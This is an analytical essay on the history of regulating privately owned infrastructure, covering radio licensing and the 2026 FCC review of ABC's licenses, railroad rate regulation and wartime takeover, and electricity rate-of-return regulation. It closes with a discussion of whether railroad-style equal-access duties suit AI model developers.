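The Supreme Court was less generous to broadcasters in 1933, when it upheld the Commission's decision to give a frequency used by two Chicago stations to one in Gary, Indiana. The Commission had done so because Illinois had more than its share of stations and Indiana had less. One of the Chicago stations, WIBO, had been broadcasting since before the 1927 Act. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that broadcasters had always invested subject to Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, so they could not complain when Congress used it. By that reasoning, a station's past spending, however large, gives it no right to keep broadcasting.

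Two other broadcasters lost their licenses over what they had said on the air. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, used his station KFKB to prescribe medicines to listeners he had never examined. The Commission refused to renew the license, and the appeals court agreed in 1931, holding that a regulator may judge a station by its past conduct without censoring it. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher, used the station licensed to his church, Trinity Methodist, to attack local officials and other religions. The Commission found the attacks "sensational rather than instructive" (quoted in Hazlett) and refused to renew that license too. The same court upheld the refusal in 1932, finding neither censorship nor a taking of property, although the Act denied the Commission any power of censorship.

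Brinkley was dangerous to patients, and a medical board or a fraud prosecution could have dealt with him. Shuler's case is more troubling because some of the people he attacked were officials whom a free press is supposed to criticize. In both cases the court treated non-renewal as a decision about a public privilege, which made it far easier to defend than a ban on speaking.

Regulators later used licenses to reshape the industry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, could not directly license the national networks, but it could license the local stations that carried their programs. In 1941 it adopted rules denying licenses to stations tied to any company that ran two networks. NBC, which ran two, sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that there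 was a "fixed natural limitation" on the number of stations that could operate without interference, and that refusing a license did not deny anyone free speech. NBC sold the weaker network, which became ABC.

### Scarcity, prices and political power

In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase argued against Frankfurter's reasoning, noting that land, labor and capital are also scarce but don't need a federal commission to allocate them. Two people cannot use the same plot to grow wheat and park cars, so the law gives one of them exclusive rights to it. Coase argued that if the law defined rights to frequencies as clearly, the government could sell them to the highest bidders.

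Coase also wanted holders to be able to trade their rights afterwards. Suppose a station could earn $50,000 more by raising its power, and the extra interference would cost its neighbor $30,000. If the neighbor holds the right to a clear signal, the two can agree on a payment between those sums and both gain. A regulator that set a fixed power limit would miss this bargain unless it happened to know both figures. As Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) stress in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Coase did not assume that markets were free of costs. He argued that government control also has costs, and that the two should be compared.

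Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists* reports that when Coase presented the proposal to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?"

Coase thought lawmakers had misunderstood the economics, but Hazlett thinks they understood it well. The *Oak Leaves* ruling had shown that courts could prevent interference by protecting property, and Congress rejected that solution within months. On Hazlett's account, established broadcasters accepted a vague duty to the public in return for protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. Hazlett also suspects that Hoover let the airwaves fall into chaos in 1926 to put pressure on Congress. The government gave broadcasters their licenses for free. From the prices at which television stations were sold, Hazlett calculated that the licenses of 492 stations in the better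 frequency band were worth about $16.9 billion in total in 1985 dollars, or some $34 million each.

Moss and Fein accept much of this history but dispute the motives. They quote many lawmakers who feared that a few owners would control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson warned in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, rivals could start new ones, but if it bought the limited number of radio stations, the public would be helpless. Selling frequencies would have solved the economic problem of scarcity but not the political one. Moss and Fein compare it to a market in votes, which would be intolerable even though it would give votes to those who wanted them most. They also point out that the ban on foreign owners removed potential buyers, which is unlikely to have pleased broadcasters who might want to sell.

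That last point is a good one, and the general fear of monopoly seems to have been sincere. But it doesn't show that Congress needed the public interest test, because Congress could have sold frequencies and limited how many each owner could hold. That approach would have left broadcasting to people with money, though in practice licensing did much the same. Moss and Fein concede that regulators favored commercial stations over religious and ideological ones from the beginning.

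Congress was already working on radio legislation months before *Oak Leaves*, so the ruling cannot have prompted it, which weakens Hazlett's version. But Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 Act in 1934, after seven years of experience with it. Hazlett (2014), a sequel also titled *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats this as key evidence of what lawmakers had intended. The re-enactment makes Coase's theory of a simple mistake harder to believe. It does less to distinguish between the other two explanations, because lawmakers who sincerely feared a radio monopoly could also have been satisfied with the results.

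Later critics doubt that licenses or private property are always necessary. Wi-Fi routers share frequencies that nobody owns, under technical rules that limit their transmission power. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports a mix of licensed and unlicensed spectrum, since his aim was to find the arrangement that works best at the lowest cost.

### Selling the licenses

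For decades the FCC chose between rival applicants through comparative hearings, long proceedings to decide which would serve the public better. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, dates this system from 1927 to 1981. Congress then permitted lotteries, and the FCC used them for many cellular telephone licenses. In 1989 one group won the license for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. A few such resales made it hard to argue that prices had no place in spectrum policy.

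Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the first one, in July 1994, sold ten paging licenses for $617 million. In March 1995 the FCC sold 99 mobile telephone licenses for $7 billion. Hazlett and colleagues count 73 auctions through 2008, which sold 27,484 licenses for $52.6 billion. A single auction that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion, and the total since 1994 now exceeds $230 billion. Congress let the FCC's general auction authority lapse in March 2023, then restored it in July 2025 until September 30, 2034.

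These sales followed only part of Coase's plan. A winning bidder still receives a license with conditions, and the FCC still decides what many frequencies may be used for. Most broadcasters paid the government nothing for their licenses, because they already held them when the auctions began. In the late 1990s the FCC also lent each television station a free second channel for the move to digital broadcasting.

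### How temporary the licenses turned out to be

On paper, the broadcaster's position has hardly changed since 1927. The *2014 US Code* (2014) still requires a license applicant to waive any claim to a frequency based on previous use, although since 1992 the law has not mentioned signing the waiver.

In practice, licenses became longer and harder to lose. The maximum term rose from three years to eight, and since 1996 the FCC has had to renew the license of any station that has served the public interest and committed no serious violations. It can consider rival applicants only after deciding against the current holder. Refusals are rare. In 1969 a court threw out the license renewal of WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, after Black viewers had complained for years about the station's treatment of civil rights. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew a Boston television license held by RKO General because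 of misconduct by its parent company.

When stations were resold, the "franchise value" that Couzens wanted to prevent appeared anyway, because a buyer who expects renewal will pay for the license as well as the transmitter. The government eventually paid stations for their frequencies too. To free spectrum for mobile phones, the FCC ran an auction, which ended in 2017, in which television stations named the price at which they would give up their channels or move. It paid 175 stations about $10 billion. The stations did not own their frequencies, and the FCC might have reclaimed them as licenses expired, but paying was quicker and avoided a fight with the industry.

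So station owners recovered most of the commercial value of the ownership that Congress had denied them, but not the independence that normally comes with it. The FCC could still open a proceeding against any station, and the station's whole business depended on the outcome.

### ABC's licenses in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the FCC ordered eight television stations owned by ABC to apply for renewal within a month. Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) reported that the applications were not due for at least two more years, and that the order came a day after President Trump told ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the president and first lady. The FCC said its reason was possible unlawful discrimination, citing the company's diversity practices. The agency had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years, according to the Knight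 Institute's *Institute files joint comment to FCC on early license renewal order*. The 1927 Act had barred the government from granting a renewal more than thirty days before a license expired.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended the agency's treatment of ABC with the old theory that the public owns the airwaves. He said broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people," receiving free use of airwaves worth billions in exchange for a duty to operate in the public interest (Noveck, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026). That describes the original bargain fairly well. But Disney bought ABC in the 1990s for about $19 billion, a price that surely reflected the licenses, so much of the value of the free grant had gone to earlier owners. The duty also doesn't settle who should judge whether a comedian is serving the public interest. TechFreedom argued in *Opposition to Petitions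 to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that if the FCC had evidence of discrimination, it should bring an ordinary enforcement case, and that it should put new public interest standards in published rules that a court could review.

ABC sued in August, and on November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of its licenses. Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, quote her finding on ABC's claim of retaliation for protected speech: "This is not a close case." She counted eleven times over two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses. The government had argued that the court should wait until the FCC refused a renewal. She disagreed, reasoning that losing a license is such an extreme penalty that the early review alone was enough to frighten an ordinary broadcaster into silence.

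The order is preliminary, and the FCC says it expects to win. AliKhan also declined to forbid informal threats in general, because ABC had not specified what further threats it expected. The ruling still gives a license holder more protection than Shuler had in 1932, without calling the license property. But it depends heavily on the officials' public statements. A regulator who wanted the same result and kept quiet about the reason would be much harder to stop, and the AI bills that require official approval would create the same danger.

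None of the eight stations has lost its license, but the pressure has already affected what ABC broadcasts. Its lawyers told the court that Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate ran on YouTube instead of television, and that the talk show *The View* had stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

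## Railroads: duties to serve, controlled rates and a wartime takeover

Private investors put up most of the money for the American railroads, and the government contributed land and loans. From the 1870s, legislatures left the companies in private hands but limited what they could charge and how far they could favor some customers over others. The federal government also ran nearly the whole system for 26 months during and after the First World War, then returned it to its owners.

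### Public aid and unequal rates

Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 and its amendments, Congress gave railroad companies alternate one-mile squares of public land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years. Federal land grants to railroads eventually totaled more than 130 million acres, an area larger than California. The land gained value when the trains arrived, so the companies profited from selling it to settlers as well as from carrying their crops. They also borrowed from private lenders against the same assets that secured the government's loans.

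Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from this history, is only partly right to conclude that the government "socialized the risks while the railroads privatized the rewards." Land-grant lines made up less than a tenth of the mileage built. The government eventually recovered most of what it had lent, and in return for its help it got low rates on its own traffic. Private investors took heavy losses, and companies with about a quarter of the country's mileage went bankrupt in the depression that began in 1893.

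Ordinary customers had no such bargain with the railroads. A farm town with only one line had to pay whatever the company charged. According to Brookings, shipping freight the short distance from such a town to Chicago could cost twice as much per unit of weight as shipping it farther on a route where railroads competed.

Railroads had a reason besides greed to charge farm towns more than competitive cities. Most of a railroad's costs, such as track and bridges, stay the same however many trains run. A low rate that wins extra traffic in a competitive city helps pay for the track, as long as it more than covers the cost of running the train. A railroad that had to charge everyone the same rate might give up the city traffic, and the farm town would then have to pay more of the cost of the track. But this does not justify the secret rebates that railroads gave to large shippers such as Standard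 Oil, which let those shippers undersell smaller rivals.

### Grain elevators and the public interest

Illinois regulated grain elevators as well as railroads. These huge storehouses in Chicago received grain from trains and loaded it onto ships. In 1871 the state required them to have a license and capped their charges at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. Munn & Scott charged more and did not get a license, so a court fined the firm $100. It had built its elevator with its own capital in 1862, nine years before the law.

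In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on a seventeenth-century English judge, Matthew Hale, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Waite argued that the elevators fit this description because nine firms controlled all fourteen of them and agreed on prices every year, and the grain of seven or eight states had to pass through them on its way east. He concluded that they might amount to a "virtual" monopoly.

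Munn & Scott's earlier investment did not exempt the firm from the price cap. Waite wrote that it had always been subject to the state's power to regulate, and that it could escape the cap by leaving the business. Leaving was a poor option for a firm whose building was designed to store grain. Waite added that if a legislature abused its power, people should resort to the polls, not the courts.

Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that the public had no more interest in buildings that store grain than in buildings where families live, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*. Field was right that Hale's phrase is vague enough to cover almost anything people need. The facts Waite cited justify regulation better than Hale's phrase does, because farmers could not easily avoid the elevators and the owners fixed prices together.

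The Court applied the same doctrine to railroads in companion cases. By the 1890s, it had retreated from Waite's advice to resort to the polls, not the courts, and judges were striking down rates that left owners too little. To do so, they had to decide what a company's capital was worth. Lawyers fought over which businesses were "affected with a public interest" until 1934, when the Court held that no closed class of such businesses existed.

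### A commission without power over rates

In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines, even for the part within their own borders. No federal law covered those journeys either. Congress had considered more than 150 bills on the problem over nearly twenty years, according to the reference entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*.

Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act* in February 1887. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges and banned rebates and any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, company, place or type of traffic. A railroad could not charge more for a short trip than for a longer one that included it, if the circumstances were substantially similar. Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of an increase, and they could no longer pool their freight or earnings. They had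 to exchange traffic fairly with connecting lines but did not have to let rivals use their tracks or terminals.

The Act also created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these duties. A shipper could complain for free, and the Commission could investigate and order the railroad to stop the violation. But if the railroad ignored the order, the Commission had to ask a court to enforce it. Courts let railroads introduce new evidence, so a company could tell the Commission little and present its main case to a judge years later.

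Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 took away most of the Commission's power. In one, the Court held that the Commission could find an old rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. A railroad that lost could therefore lower its rate by a trivial amount and wait for the next complaint. In the other, the Court held that competition at the far end of a line could make circumstances dissimilar, which excused most of the unequal rates the short-haul rule was supposed to stop. By 1905 the Commission had taken sixteen rate cases to the Supreme Court and lost fifteen.

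Congress fixed this with the Hepburn Act of 1906. After a complaint and a hearing, the Commission could now replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum rate. The order took effect unless a court suspended it, so a railroad that objected had to sue, and shippers could pay the lower rate in the meantime. The Act also barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railroad that owned a coal mine could easily favor its own coal. In 1910 Congress let the Commission suspend proposed rate increases and made the railroads justify them.

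Some critics think that regulation then became too strict. William Cunningham, a transportation economist, reports that the railroads' net operating income fell from $805 million in 1910 to $679 million in 1915. In *Transportation* (Cunningham, 1929), he blames rising costs and wages together with the Commission's reluctance to allow higher rates. Traffic growth had also slowed, so the Commission was probably not responsible for the whole decline. But the companies cut back on new equipment shortly before the country needed as much as it could get.

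### The takeover of December 1917

War orders from Europe filled the railroads in 1916. By the end of that year they were more than 114,000 freight cars short, according to Financial History, the magazine of the Museum of American Finance. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the companies set up a joint board to run their lines as one system, but loaded trains still backed up around the Atlantic ports.

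The board's main difficulty was that sending freight by the best route took income from some companies and gave it to others. Wilson (1917) pointed out in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that the board had no authority to compensate the losers. Cunningham adds that even voluntary cooperation may have violated the antitrust laws. So some of the obstacles to private management came from rules Congress had written to keep the railroads competing.

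President Wilson took control of the railroads at noon on December 28, 1917, under a 1916 statute that let the President take over transportation systems in wartime. Unlike the 1952 steel seizure, the takeover therefore raised no questions about acting without Congress. Wilson appointed William McAdoo, his Treasury Secretary and son-in-law, Director General of Railroads.

McAdoo left the company staffs in place and divided the country into seven regions. He appointed experienced railroad managers to run the regions and, according to Financial History (2024), told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies. Shareholders still owned the railroads, but the government had taken the right to control them.

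In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation at a yearly rental of up to each railroad's average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A company that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those three years would receive $10 million a year. If its lines earned $13 million under federal control, the government would keep the extra $3 million, and if they earned $4 million, the government would cover the $6 million shortfall. Rentals nationwide totaled more than $900 million a year.

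These were good terms, because the three years included all of 1916, when the railroads had earned their best return yet. The government also promised to return the lines in substantially the same repair as when it took them over. In exchange, the companies could not raise their dividends without the President's approval. An owner who rejected the rental could still collect up to 90 percent of the estimated amount and seek the rest from a panel of referees, and then in court. Congress was less generous in its later laws on radio and atomic energy.

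According to Cunningham, the government relieved the congestion within a few months, and in 1918 the railroads carried more traffic than in any earlier year. The government also raised wages and advanced most of the money for $1.2 billion of new track and equipment, although the companies later bore most of the cost.

The Treasury lost about $1.66 billion on the takeover. According to Time, James Davis, a later Director General, estimated that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months. The government then guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after returning the lines, which cost another $536 million. The railroads claimed a further $768 million for poor maintenance.

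These losses are weak evidence that governments run businesses badly, though opponents of public ownership took them as proof. Average wages had risen by about half while freight and passenger rates rose by about a quarter, so the Treasury was partly subsidizing shippers and travelers. The companies did no better at first. According to the *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921), the large railroads' net earnings available for capital fell from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920, when private managers were in charge for ten months. That fall is also weak evidence against private managers, because a federal board raised wages again in July, the Commission's large rate increases took effect only in late August, and for six months the guarantee gave the companies little reason to save money.

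### The Plumb Plan and the return to owners

Railroad workers had done well under federal control and wanted to make it permanent. Glenn Plumb, a lawyer for their unions, proposed in 1919 that the government buy the railroads with public bonds and lease them to a new corporation. The President, the managers and the other employees would each choose five of its fifteen directors. The government and the workforce would share any surplus, and large surpluses would lead to lower rates.

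Some reformers outside the unions also wanted public ownership. A witness in the congressional hearings on the *Extension of Government Control of Railroads* argued that the war had shifted the burden of proof to opponents of public ownership. McAdoo asked for five more years of federal control so that the country could test it in peacetime. Congress rejected both ideas. It had stated in the 1918 law that the takeover was an emergency measure that settled nothing about future ownership, and had required the lines to be returned within 21 months after a peace treaty.

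The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control on March 1 of that year. The owners recovered their property because Congress had set the rent and the terms for ending federal control in law during the First World War. Congress left the President's power to take over the railroads in wartime in place, but the companies ran their own lines in the Second World War, apart from about three weeks of nominal government control during a wage dispute.

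### Taking back half of the excess

The 1920 Act also tried to solve a problem with uniform rates. Competing railroads have to charge about the same, since shippers will otherwise use the cheaper one. A rate high enough to keep a weak line in business will give an efficient or well-placed line a large profit. Congress told the Commission to set rates at which the railroads in each region would earn a fair return as a group, and to "recapture" half of whatever any single railroad earned above 6 percent of the value of its property.

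The rule works as follows for a railroad with property worth $10 million:

| Net operating income | Return before recapture | Excess over 6 percent | Paid to the Commission | Placed in the company's reserve | Return after payment, including the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 4% | None | None | None | 4% |
| $800,000 | 8% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 7% |
| $1,200,000 | 12% | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 9% |

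The company could use its reserve only to pay interest, rent and dividends in years when it earned less than 6 percent. Once the reserve reached 5 percent of the property's value, or $500,000 in this example, the company could spend its half of any new excess as it liked. The Commission would use the other half to make loans to railroads or to buy equipment for them. A weak railroad could borrow from this fund, but nobody would cover its losses.

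A small Texas railroad refused to pay after exceeding the limit by $21,666 in ten months of 1920 and by $33,767 in 1921. In *Dayton-Goose Creek Ry. v. U.S.* (1924), the Supreme Court rejected its claim that recapture took its property. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the company had never owned the excess because the statute made it only a trustee of that money. Broadcasters lost their frequencies in much the same way three years later, when Congress defined their rights to exclude what the government wanted to keep. Taft made a better argument when he wrote that owners who invest in a public service can expect only a fair return, and that this company would still have about 8 percent after paying.

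Recapture still failed, partly because the amount due depended on the value of each railroad's property, which the companies disputed for years. Most also had little income to recapture. By Cunningham's figures, the large railroads together earned only 2.9 to 5.2 percent a year on their investment from 1921 to 1927. Time reported that after a decade the Commission itself thought the rule unenforceable.

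Through recapture, Congress had limited what successful owners could earn without guaranteeing the others a fair return. In 1933 it abolished recapture, dropped every pending claim and returned the money already collected. One Virginia railroad then challenged in court the income tax on the earnings it had been allowed to keep, but lost, as Soper (1938) recounts in *Richmond, F. & P. R. v. Early*.

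### Deregulation after 1980

Trucks, cars and airplanes took much of the railroads' business after the Second World War, but the Commission still controlled their rates and could stop them from closing unprofitable lines. Penn Central, the largest railroad in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970. Congress created a government-backed company, Conrail, to take over its lines and those of several other failed railroads. The federal government put about $7 billion into Conrail and sold it to investors in 1987 for less than $2 billion.

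The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with shippers. Regulators can still decide whether a rate is reasonable, but only if the railroad faces no effective competition and charges more than 180 percent of its variable cost. If a shipment adds $1,000 to the railroad's costs, for example, nobody can challenge a rate of $1,800 or less. But the act kept the railroads' old duty to carry freight on reasonable request.

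The industry recovered quickly. By the railroads' own figures, inflation-adjusted revenue per ton-mile was still roughly 40 percent lower in the early 2020s than in 1981, and productivity had more than doubled. Most economists credit the Staggers Act with much of the recovery, because it let railroads close little-used lines and offer discounts for full trains.

The figures probably overstate how much deregulation lowered prices, however. Railroads began carrying much more coal over long distances in full trains, which is cheap per ton-mile, so the average rate would have fallen even without discounts. Congress also deregulated trucking that year, which put pressure on rail rates, and smaller crews and better locomotives cut costs. The lower average also hides differences between shippers. Mergers reduced about forty large railroads to six by 2023, and a chemical plant or grain elevator served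 by only one of them can still pay far more than a customer with a choice. Real rates began rising again around 2004. The record after 1980 is strong evidence against the Commission's detailed control of railroads that had competitors, but much weaker evidence about railroads in 1906, when most shippers could not use trucks instead.

### Britain's option to buy

In 1844 Parliament gave the British government the right to buy any railway authorized from then on, once 21 years had passed. The price would be 25 times the line's average yearly profit over the previous three years, though a less profitable company could ask arbitrators to raise the price to reflect its prospects. When the first options came due in the 1860s, a royal commission advised against using them, and the government never did. Investors knew about the option and its price before they built, and they still built a great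 many railways.

A Labour government finally nationalized the railways under the Transport Act of 1947. The government based the price on the recent market prices of the companies' securities and paid just over £900 million in government-guaranteed stock that yielded 3 percent. The owner of shares valued at £100 exchanged an uncertain dividend for a safe £3 a year. Many shareholders complained that they had lost income, while critics on the left thought the price too high for worn-out track and trains. The public railway had to pay about £27 million a year in interest on this stock regardless of how much traffic it carried, and from 1956 its revenue no longer covered even its operating costs.

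Parliament broke up British Rail in the 1990s. Private companies won temporary franchises to run passenger trains, and a separate company, Railtrack, owned the track. Passenger numbers more than doubled over the next 25 years, though a growing economy helped and taxpayers still paid large subsidies. In 2000 a cracked rail caused a derailment at Hatfield that killed four people, and the cost of emergency repairs helped push Railtrack into insolvency the following year. A nonprofit company, Network Rail, took over the track in 2002, and official statisticians reclassified it as part of the public sector in 2014.

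Passenger services are now returning to the state as well. Under a law passed in November 2024, the government takes over each franchise when its contract ends. South Western Railway was the first, in May 2025. Two other operators followed that year, and West Midlands Trains followed in February 2026. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027. It does not have to buy the franchises, because they expire. Private leasing companies still own most of the trains, so the state continues to pay rent for them. A government that grants control for a fixed term can take it back cheaply when the term ends, but companies with only a few years left have little reason to invest.

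### Equal access to an AI model

A Brookings essay calls for applying the principle of the 1887 Act to AI. It appeared after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure, a remark she soon qualified. The essay argues that public money helped the railroads build networks that other businesses depended on, and that Congress took decades to correct the abuses because it had attached too few conditions at the start. In the essay's view, data center owners who receive taxpayer support should have to offer computing power on fair and equal terms. It also calls for open access to the models themselves and for companies to stop favoring their own products.

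This argument depends on public support, and private investors still pay for most frontier AI. To regulate a privately financed developer in the same way, a legislature would need an argument closer to the one in *Munn*. The elevator owners in that case had used only their own money, but they fixed prices together and farmers had no way around them. The leading AI developers compete for customers and set their prices separately, though that could change if one got far ahead or a few companies came to control most of the computing power.

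The essay also treats computing capacity as something people can share without using it up. That is true of a model's weights, which anyone can copy, but a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. A duty to serve everyone would therefore need rules for allocating chips during shortages, as railroads needed rules for distributing freight cars.

A law modeled on the 1887 Act would require a developer to publish its prices, charge them to everyone who buys the same service, and give notice before raising them. Customers who paid the same would get the same version of the model, at the same speed and with the same usage limits. These rules would also apply to the developer's own products. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that compete with its coding tool, and it could harm them by giving its own tool a new model a month early. The law would not necessarily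 require a developer to hand over its weights, just as the 1887 Act did not require railroads to share their tracks.

Anthropic has refused a customer partly for commercial reasons. In June 2025 it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding startup. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. A regulator applying the railroad rules would probably have rejected the first reason and asked for evidence of the second.

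Safety reasons are harder to dismiss. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. An equal-access rule without a safety exception would have forced Anthropic to sell the model to people who wanted to break into computers. Yet the group included Google and Amazon, which are large investors in Anthropic. A small security company left out of the group might reasonably have suspected that it was being put at a disadvantage to benefit others.

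The 1887 Act banned only "undue" preferences, so a similar law for AI could allow a developer to limit access for good reasons. The railroads' experience with dangerous cargo suggests that safety agencies, rather than the developer, might judge those reasons. Chlorine can kill many people if a tank car leaks, and Union Pacific did not want to haul it long distances from a plant in Utah when buyers had closer suppliers. In 2009 the federal railroad regulator ordered the company to quote a rate. It held that safety agencies had already decided how to transport chlorine, and that a railroad could not refuse cargo that met their standards.

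AI has no comparable body of safety standards yet, so a duty to serve adopted today would override the developer's safety judgment without replacing it. Congress could avoid this by starting the duty only after a regulator clears a model for general release, and by letting developers refuse users who try to misuse it. Such a law would have protected Windsurf, which was using models already on sale, and left Anthropic free to hold back Mythos Preview.

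## Electricity: regulated private monopoly or public ownership

The head of Chicago's electric company asked for government control of its rates, though railroad owners mostly fought control of theirs. Private investors had paid for most American power plants and wires, and from 1907 state after state let them keep their property. Each company got a protected territory in exchange for letting a commission set its prices. Other governments chose to own the industry, as the federal government did in the Tennessee Valley and Britain and France did after the Second World War.

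### Why one set of wires is cheaper than two

Suppose that wiring a town costs $1 million a year, however many of its 10,000 households sign up, and that supplying each household with power costs another $200 a year. One company can serve everyone for $3 million, or $300 per household. If two companies each wire the whole town and serve half the households, each spends $2 million, or $400 per household. Economists call a market like this a natural monopoly, because one firm can supply all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms.

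Competition in such a market tends not to last. Once both companies have laid their wires, each gains from any customer who pays more than $200. If they bid the price down to $200, neither can pay for its wires, so they merge or one goes bankrupt, and the remaining company can then charge $500.

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison, described this pattern in June 1898 to the industry's trade association, of which he was president. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints his argument. He said that acute competition "frightens the investor," which raises companies' borrowing costs, and that the rivals "invariably come together" in the end. Customers then pay for the duplicate wires and the expensive loans. He proposed exclusive franchises, with public bodies setting charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit."

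Insull also wanted to prevent city ownership. He argued that voters who disliked how a city ran its power plant could reform it only by voting out the party in power. This is a serious reason to keep the operator and its supervisor separate, though Insull would have lost his business under city ownership. McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, writes that Insull's call for public control shocked his contemporaries. Other executives came to agree with him over the next decade as more cities built their own plants. In July 1907, Wisconsin became the first state to give a commission power over utility charges, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *November Birthdays*.

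### How a commission sets the price

Rate-of-return regulation uses this formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + allowed return × (capital invested − depreciation)

The amount in parentheses is called the rate base. For example, a company that has spent $1,000 million on its plant and already written off $400 million of that as depreciation has a rate base of $600 million. Its operating costs are $250 million a year, including $40 million for the current year's depreciation. At an allowed return of 8 percent, it may earn $48 million for its investors and collect $298 million from its customers. If it sells 3 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is just under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

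If the company builds nothing, its rate base falls to $560 million the next year and its return to $44.8 million. The owners must keep investing to keep their income from shrinking. The commission sets prices that should produce the 8 percent return, but it does not guarantee it. If sales are lower than expected, the owners traditionally take the loss until the next rate case.

### What the investors were owed

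The formula does not specify how to measure the capital, and companies fought over this for half a century. Nebraska capped railroad freight rates in 1893, and shareholders sued. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the caps and held that a company is entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it uses for the public. Judges were to consider what the property had cost, what it would cost to build now, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, and its likely earnings, giving each whatever weight seemed right. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Justice John Marshall Harlan added that expert commissions would set fairer rates than legislatures, and many states later created them.

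The fair-value test was partly circular. A company's share price depends on the rates it can charge, so a commission that based rates on the share price would be assuming the rates it was supposed to set. The test also encouraged companies to argue for valuing their property at replacement cost whenever prices had risen. In 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not require any single formula for setting rates, and in 1944 it abandoned the fair-value test.

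The later case concerned Hope Natural Gas, a West Virginia company that sold most of its gas for use in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Hope had operated since 1898, but Congress put its interstate prices under a federal commission only in 1938. The two sides calculated its allowed income as follows:

| | Federal Power Commission | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $33.7 million, from actual cost less depreciation | $66 million, from the cost of rebuilding less depreciation |
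| Return | 6.5% | At least 8% |
| Yearly income for investors | $2.2 million | At least $5.3 million |

Hope also wanted credit for about $17 million of older spending, mostly on drilling wells. The Commission refused because the company had already charged customers for that spending as operating costs and would have collected the money twice.

In *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), the Court upheld the Commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that fair value is "the end product of the process of rate-making," so it cannot be the starting point. Rates are lawful and constitutional if their total effect is reasonable. That effect is reasonable if the company can operate successfully, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk.

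Investors were therefore owed a return on roughly what they had put in, and had no claim to what the business would have been worth without price control. They could also lose some of the investment itself. In 1989 the Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped utilities from charging customers for canceled nuclear plants, even though the spending had been sensible at the time.

### Whether regulation worked

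In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices between 1912 and 1937 in states with and without regulatory commissions. After allowing for differences such as fuel costs, hydropower and the size of cities, they found no significant effect of regulation on average prices. They suspected that commissions could not judge a company's costs well enough to force them down, and that utilities had less monopoly power than people assumed because customers could use other fuels.

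But cities in states without a commission often set rates through franchises, so the study mainly tested whether state officials did better than city councils, rather than whether regulation did better than none. With fewer than fifty states to compare, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the states that adopted commissions first had unusually low prices and profits beforehand, and that both rose afterward. This fits regulatory capture, the theory that an industry comes to control its regulator and uses it against customers and competitors. But it also fits Insull's account, in which price wars had pushed rates below cost and companies could not raise money to expand.

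Regulatory capture has clearly happened in some cases. In 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, admitted paying about $60 million to secure a law that made electricity customers subsidize two nuclear plants. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator. But in the 1980s, commissions across the country refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars of overspending on nuclear plants, which captured regulators would be unlikely to do.

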